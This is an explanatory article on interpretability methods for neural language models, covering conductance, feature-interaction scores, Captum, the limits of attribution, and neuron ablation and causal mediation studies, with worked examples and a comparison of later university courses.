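The row totals are the Integrated Gradients scores and the column totals are the conductances. Completeness holds for every layer, so the conductances of the neurons in each layer add up to the full 8.

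Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance mainly on an image classifier, where they analyzed filters, or groups of related neurons. For each image, 5 to 10 of the classifier's 5,484 filters accounted for the classification, and ablating an average of 3.7 of the highest-scoring ones changed the predicted label. In a text classifier for reviews, by contrast, many filters influenced each prediction, and most contributed to either positive or negative sentiment but not both.

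Conductance did worse than gradient times activation, which takes much less compute, in one test. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with the drop in output when the researchers ablated a filter, while those of gradient times activation correlated at 0.92. The researchers argued that ablating filters one at a time is almost the same as measuring a gradient, which gives gradient times activation an unfair advantage. The objection is reasonable, and conductance did better in a separate test, where classifiers had to recognise images using only five selected filters (69% accuracy against 57%).

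The original implementation of conductance was slow. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that total conductance equals path-based Integrated Gradients computed on the hidden layer itself, which ordinary gradient software can handle. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied this version to a model that ranks documents for a search query.

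### Why interactions need their own scores

A second invented function, $g = 2.5x_1 + x_2$, also outputs 8 at (2, 3), and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give scores of 5 and 3. But removing $x_2$ lowers $g$ by 3 and $f$ by 6. In $f$, "very" matters only because it strengthens "good", and a single score per word cannot show that.

In Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, pairs of features get scores as well. With two features, the main effect of each is what it adds to the baseline on its own, here 2 and 0. The interaction is whatever remains:

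$$f(2,3) - f(2,0) - f(0,3) + f(0,0) = 8 - 2 - 0 + 0 = 6$$

With more features, the index averages this difference over random orderings, using the features that come before both members of the pair as context. When the researchers applied it to film reviews, the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the score.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, took another route, called Integrated Hessians. A feature's Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the inputs, so they applied Integrated Gradients to it a second time. Write $d = x - x'$ for the step from the baseline to the input, and $f_{ij}$ for the mixed second derivative of $f$, which measures how the effect of one feature changes as the other rises. For $i \neq j$ the result is

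$$\Gamma_{ij} = d_i\, d_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 uv\, f_{ij}(x' + uv\,d)\; du\, dv$$

In the example, the mixed second derivative is 1 and the double integral is ¼, so $\Gamma_{12} = 6 \times ¼ = 1.5$. $\Gamma_{21}$ is also 1.5, so their sum, the interaction, is 3. Subtracting 1.5 from each original score gives the main effects, 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

| Method | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction |
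|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated Hessians | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The two methods differ in what they do with the 6 from the product. Under the Shapley-Taylor index, a pure interaction adds nothing to main effects. Integrated Hessians splits the product into halves of 3 and then splits each half again, so half of the interaction ends up in the main effects. For this function the Shapley-Taylor answer is easier to defend, since "very" does nothing alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, found that such methods generally differ in how they distribute interactions, and concluded that users need to choose a method that suits their goal.

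Janizek and colleagues used the sentence "this movie was not bad" to show why these scores are useful. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

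The third method, Archipelago, comes from *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020). It finds pairs of features whose effects do not simply add up and merges overlapping pairs into separate "islands". It then scores each island by putting its features into the baseline and measuring the change in output. In the example, both inputs form one island with a score of 8, which is easy to read but no longer separates the effect of "good" alone from what "very" adds.

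### What Captum computes

Captum provides most of these methods through one programming interface. The PyTorch team's paper on it distinguishes three levels of attribution. Primary attribution divides the output among the inputs (5 and 3 in the example), and layer attribution divides it among the neurons of a hidden layer (6 and 2). Neuron attribution divides the value of one hidden neuron among the inputs, so $h_1$, whose value is 6, is divided into 3 and 3.

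To explain what a text classifier makes of "The acting saved a dull plot", a user would proceed as follows:

1. Split the text into tokens, the words or word pieces that the model reads, and choose the output to explain, such as the score for "good review".
2. Choose a baseline, for example a row of padding tokens of the same length.
3. Apply Integrated Gradients at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Token IDs are arbitrary integers, so a gradient with respect to them would be meaningless.
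4. Collect the scores. With six tokens and BERT's 768 dimensions, there are 4,608 of them.
5. Add up the 768 scores of each token to get one score per token. The total stays the same, so completeness still holds.
6. Check the "convergence delta", the amount by which the scores fail to add up, and increase the number of steps if it is large.

The PyTorch team did this with a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, and coloured words green if they supported the predicted class and red if they counted against it.

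The paper also added two measures of quality that Yeh and colleagues had proposed in 2019. *Infidelity* compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs when someone perturbs the input. For methods whose scores include the distance from the baseline, one can write it as

$$\mathrm{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i r_i \phi_i - (f(x) - f(\tilde{x}))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

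where $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed input and $r_i$ is how far feature $i$ has moved towards its baseline, from 0 to 1. In the example, removing $x_2$ should cost 3 according to Integrated Gradients but costs 6, a squared error of 9. Removing $x_1$ also gives an error of 9, and removing both gives 0. If the three perturbations are equally likely, the infidelity is 6, against 12 for gradient times input. If the test only ever removes one input at a time, however, gradient times input scores a perfect 0 and Integrated Gradients scores 9. The choice of perturbations can therefore decide which method wins.

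*Maximum sensitivity* is the largest change in the scores when the input changes slightly. If both inputs in the example rise by 0.03, the radius that the PyTorch team used for film reviews, the scores change from 5 and 3 to about 5.11 and 3.08. Low sensitivity is desirable but is weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that gave the same scores whatever the input would have a sensitivity of zero.

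Captum's current documentation still describes the library as "in beta and under active development". The library now also includes methods that trace predictions to training examples or user-defined concepts. Its list of algorithms includes none of the tutorial's three interaction methods, although users can group features and score them together.

The largest addition for language came with version 0.7. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) describes how the library was adapted to models that generate text. Captum explains the log probability of a chosen continuation, which it computes by summing the log probabilities of the continuation's tokens. Users can treat whole phrases as features and specify a plausible replacement for each. For instance, deleting "Palm" from "Palm Coast" leaves a city that does not exist, so replacing the whole name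 with "Seattle" is better.

They demonstrated this on a prompt that had the model complete the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing on a log scale, meaning it made golfing about 2.9 times as probable. "Dave" scored 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, which suggests that the model may associate hobbies with gender. In another test, they put four labelled example reviews in the prompt before asking about a positive review. All four examples, including the only positive one, lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer. These are single demonstrations, but they show how attribution can reveal things a developer would not have thought to look for.

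### How far can the scores be trusted?

The scores depend on the baseline. In the example, Integrated Gradients gives 5 and 3 from (0, 0), 3 and 3 from (1, 1), and 8 and 0 from (0, 3). Each pair adds up to the correct difference in output (8, 6 and 8), but the first and third divide the same total very differently. A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended embeddings of all zeros, though they acknowledged that these do not correspond to any valid text. Replacing a word with a plausible alternative avoids that problem, but the score for "Dave" then depends on whether the replacement is "Sarah" or "Michael".

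Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that no method that is both complete and linear can guarantee better answers than random guessing about how a model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. A method is "linear" in this sense if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

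An example with one feature shows why. Take the invented functions $4x$ and $12x - 4x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Both go from 0 to 8, so completeness requires a score of 8 in both cases. But at $x = 2$ their slopes are 4 and −4, so raising the feature slightly would increase the first function's output and decrease the second's. The plain gradient, which lacks completeness, captures this difference.

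The theorem has three main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, though Bilodeau and colleagues expected the proof to extend to features with many discrete values.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include many piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, while linear models do not.

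The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so a method could fail it and still work well on most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore added experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, where the methods could also fail on average. None of the datasets was text, and someone analysing a review usually wants to know how removing a word changes the prediction, not how a tiny shift in its embedding does. The theorem is therefore less directly relevant to the tutorial's main use. But attributions are not a reliable guide to deletions either, since $f$ and $g$ had the same scores but their outputs fell by different amounts when $x_2$ was removed.

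Defenders of these methods can reply that attribution has a different purpose, which is to divide the gap between two outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still calls Shapley values "a convincing candidate" for explaining single predictions, based on Lundberg and Lee's three properties. These arguments support using attribution to divide the gap, but they do not help users who want to predict what the model will do next.

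The practical case for attribution is stronger. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry model gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours in a molecule, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, they found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. Someone who sees that score can swap in other names and run the model again. This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model many times. Attribution helps here by narrowing down which of the thousands of possible changes to try.

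## Do these methods show causes, and what have later courses added?

Swapping "charles" for another name and rerunning the model is a small experiment on the input. Researchers can do the same kind of experiment on a neuron, and the result may conflict with both the probe and the attribution score.

Take an invented network with the output $f = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$. Both neurons have the value 1 on sentences that contain a verb and 0 on the rest. A third neuron, $h_3$, always has the same value as $h_1$ but has no connection to the output. For a sentence with a verb and a baseline of zero, the results are:

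| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read "verb" from it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fall in output when only this neuron goes to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three neurons encode the presence of a verb, and two of them get credit for the output. But switching off any one neuron doesn't change the output, because either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is enough to keep it at 1. Switching off both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lowers it to 0.

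The tutorial's methods for interpreting neurons mostly support claims about what a neuron encodes, while its "causation analysis" mostly supports claims about how much of a prediction a formula attributes to a word or neuron. These attributions have some causal basis, since a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and SHAP and Archipelago replace parts of the input and rerun the model. But showing that a neuron affects the output requires changing that neuron and observing the result.

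Sajjad and colleagues did cite experiments of that kind, but mainly as evaluations and applications of neuron methods. The most directly causal experiments therefore appeared mainly in the half on neurons rather than in the part named after causation.

### Switching neurons off and turning them up

Their list included an ablation study by Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. It tested a recurrent model with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", for example, the verb must agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. The model passed if it gave "greet" a higher probability than "greets". The researchers then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

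Only two units consistently lowered accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences, where a noun that differs in number from the subject comes before the verb.

| Beginning of sentence | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | fell by less than 10 |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2% | fell by less than 10 | 54.2% |

On easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", the model did not depend on any single unit. The other units still encoded number, but only that of the most recent noun. The model had a distributed mechanism for short distances and two specialised units for long ones, so a test with only easy sentences would have missed those two units. Even on naturally occurring sentences, removing unit 988 had little effect.

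Lakretz and colleagues also found that each of the two units stored the subject's number, kept it through intervening nouns, and had output weights that separated singular from plural verbs. This evidence of how the units worked makes their causal explanation much more convincing than the drop in accuracy alone would.

Bau and colleagues went further and used neurons to steer translations. In their erasure test, zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons of 500 in an English–Spanish model cost 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score for similarity to a reference translation, while zeroing the bottom 50 cost 2 to 3. They then looked for neurons that predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense, and set them to

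$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average for the current tense and $\mu_2$ its average for the desired one. If past verbs average −0.4 and present verbs 0.6 (invented figures), $\beta = -1$ sets the neuron to 0.6 and $\beta = -2$ pushes it to 1.6.

Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 820 of 1,225 cases (67%) and lowered BLEU by about 2 points. The reverse worked in 49% of cases. Success rates were lower for number (37%) and gender (21%), even with five neurons each, and adding more neurons for gender did not help. Extreme neuron values produced nonsense that could still count as a success, so the success rates mean little without the BLEU scores. For example, "The interested parties" became "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which counts as a success for number because it is singular.

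### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues took the framework of *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) from research on medical treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The aspirin is a "mediator". In a language model, the treatment is changing a word, and the mediator can be a neuron.

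Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Write $y(a, b)$ for the ratio when the prompt contains word $a$ but the neuron has the value it would have for word $b$. The three effects are then

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

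$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect is the proportional change in the ratio when the word becomes "man" but the neuron keeps its value for "nurse". The indirect effect is the proportional change when the word stays "nurse" but the neuron takes its value for "man". If that raised the ratio from 0.14 to a hypothetical 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1.

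Vig and colleagues averaged such effects over prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. In a separate test on pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

The neurons also strengthened one another's effects. Their indirect effects added up to 4.0 when measured one at a time, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. A study that tests neurons individually can therefore miss most of their combined effect.

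More than half of the important neurons were in the embedding layer and the first hidden layer. Large effects in the embedding layer are unsurprising, because the researchers changed neurons at the position of the profession word, and giving the embedding of "nurse" all the values of "man" is the same as replacing the word. The attention heads, whose effects were concentrated in the middle layers, are more informative about how the model connects a pronoun to a profession.

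### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The tutorial's proceedings paper does not cite the most direct test of this question, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from BERT's final representations and checked whether it could still predict words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads. If it reads only the first number of the vector (3, 2), the vector becomes (0, 2).
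3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. Word accuracy was high before any removal, at about 94%, because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
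|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries accurately, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with a property's importance for word prediction, though six is a very small sample.

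There is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Removing this information did far more damage than removing random directions, and accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the researchers supplied the detailed tags again and retrained the last step. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weak, because the test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 destroys nearly everything. When the researchers repeated the test with the target words hidden, targeted and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.67%.

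### Zero is not always neutral

Setting a neuron to zero is meant to remove its information, but it can also introduce a new signal. Suppose a neuron's value is always between 4 and 6, and later layers respond to small differences within that range. Zero is then an extreme value that those layers never received in training, and the output may collapse for that reason alone. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns of this and compares zeroing with *mean ablation*, which uses the neuron's average, here perhaps 5. *Resample ablation* uses the neuron's value on some other input, perhaps 4.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling "probably the most principled" choice, because the values occur naturally.

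Both alternatives remove less than zeroing does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the comparison texts. If every comparison text is an English question, for example, the neuron can still encode that the text is an English question.

Zeroing can be the milder method. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly less damage to image classifiers than using the mean. It is therefore sensible to try more than one method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by repeating its main experiments with mean ablation.

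The two number units may be an example of the problem. Unit 988 stores a strongly negative value for a singular subject and, in the mechanism that Lakretz and colleagues proposed, a value near zero for a plural one. The rest of the network may therefore have processed a zero more like "plural" than like missing information.

### Joining the two halves

The tutorial spent ten minutes on concept-based interpretation, which explains a prediction by the concepts behind it. *A Web-based Tool for Discovery of Latent Concepts*, a 2023 poster from the presenters' research group, NeuroX, gave the aim as combining what a model has learned with what it uses to predict.

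Three of the four presenters worked out a full method with Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, which they presented at EMNLP. Their example was the word "trump". Highlighting it does not show whether the model took it as a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. Their method, LACOAT, has four steps:

1. Run the training texts through the model and group the resulting word vectors into 400 or 600 clusters. Each cluster is a "latent concept", for example adverbs of degree.
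2. Score the words of a new sentence with Integrated Gradients and keep the top words that together hold half of the total attribution.
3. Use a logistic regression to assign the vector of each of these words to a cluster.
4. Ask ChatGPT to describe what the cluster and the sentence have in common.

The method answers both of the tutorial's questions, but its concepts are clusters of whole vectors. It does not use individual neurons, which took up half of the tutorial's schedule in 2021.

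Four annotators judged explanations of 50 predictions. The clusters helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, and ChatGPT's descriptions helped in 17. Among the 22 wrong predictions, the descriptions helped in one case. ChatGPT often replied that it saw no relationship, which annotators found unhelpful, although that reply could be a warning that the prediction was wrong.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, depended on the concepts. They subtracted a cluster's average vector from the vector the model uses to classify the whole text. This changed the predicted label for 43.98% of film reviews, 46.44% of comments in a toxicity test and 8.83% of sentence pairs in an inference test. Subtracting random vectors of the same size changed fewer than 1% of labels.

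This evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. A text's vector is usually close to the average of its own cluster, so subtracting that average can leave very little. For example, (4.0, 3.0) minus (3.8, 3.1) is (0.2, −0.1). The classifier then has almost no information left to use, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 55.9%, not far above guessing. Subtracting a random vector leaves most of the original information intact. Also, 95% of RoBERTa's film-review clusters consisted almost entirely of positive reviews or almost entirely of negative ones. The test therefore cannot show whether the model relied on a specific concept or only on the review being positive. Subtracting the average of a different positive cluster would have been a better control.

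### What courses teach now

Later courses teach interventions as a separate topic. Huang (2025) taught causal intervention alongside probing and attribution in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a guest lecture for Stanford's language-processing course CS224N. On one slide, Huang warned that probes do not distinguish between concepts that a model encodes and those it uses.

The lecture's main example is a prompt asking whether an item that costs $5.87 is priced between $10.20 and $18.70. A probe predicted with over 95% accuracy how the price compared with the lower limit. To find out whether the model used this comparison, researchers used *activation patching*, which means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They copied activations from a run on another prompt, in which the price was above the lower limit. If the model relied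 on the comparison, its answer should change from "no" to "yes", since $5.87 is below the upper limit. Vig and colleagues had already used this method with "nurse" and "man".

Huang also described a test of 300 explanations, all with high confidence scores, that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a version of GPT-2. The explanations scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 for predicting when a neuron would be active. When researchers intervened on the neurons, the explanations did about as well as a random baseline.

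*Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) spent much less time on the general-purpose methods. The researchers, from Tilburg University and the University of Amsterdam, taught the tutorial in Malta on 21 March 2024 at EACL, the European counterpart of NAACL. The first half hour covered probing, attribution and behavioural tests, along with their limitations. The rest covered *circuits*, the small sets of connected components that carry out a particular task, and how transformers mix information between words. The reading list included both Vig's study and amnesic probing.

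The subject has also spread to other courses. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* puts "particular emphasis on causal methods", and Stanford received more than 200 applications for the course's first run in spring 2026. Chang's University of Massachusetts lecture, *Interpretability*, starts with single neurons but soon moves to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, each ideally with one meaning.

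The table compares the topics in these courses' schedules and slides. A dash means that a topic is not listed.

| Topic | EACL 2024 | CS224N 2025 | CS 221M 2026 | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attribution to inputs | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Meaning of single neurons | – | as a case study | – | yes |
| Interventions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Circuits | yes | – | – | yes |
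| Sparse autoencoders | – | – | yes | yes |

The four later courses have kept probes and input attribution more than the 2021 tutorial's other methods. None of them covers neuron rankings, conductance or the three interaction methods. Chang's slides include the heading "Most Neurons do NOT Have a Clear Meaning".

Only one of the later teaching documents mentions the 2021 tutorial. *Explanation in the Era of LLMs* (Wiegreffe, 2024), presented at NAACL 2024, lists it as a resource and links to its slides and recording. The 2024 slides introduce neuron analysis with papers by Bau, Dalvi, and Mu and Andreas, and cite the Qatar group's survey on the pitfalls of neuron analysis before turning to sparse autoencoders and activation patching. The tutorial was still recommended three years later, but the slides don't show that it influenced how anyone else taught the subject.
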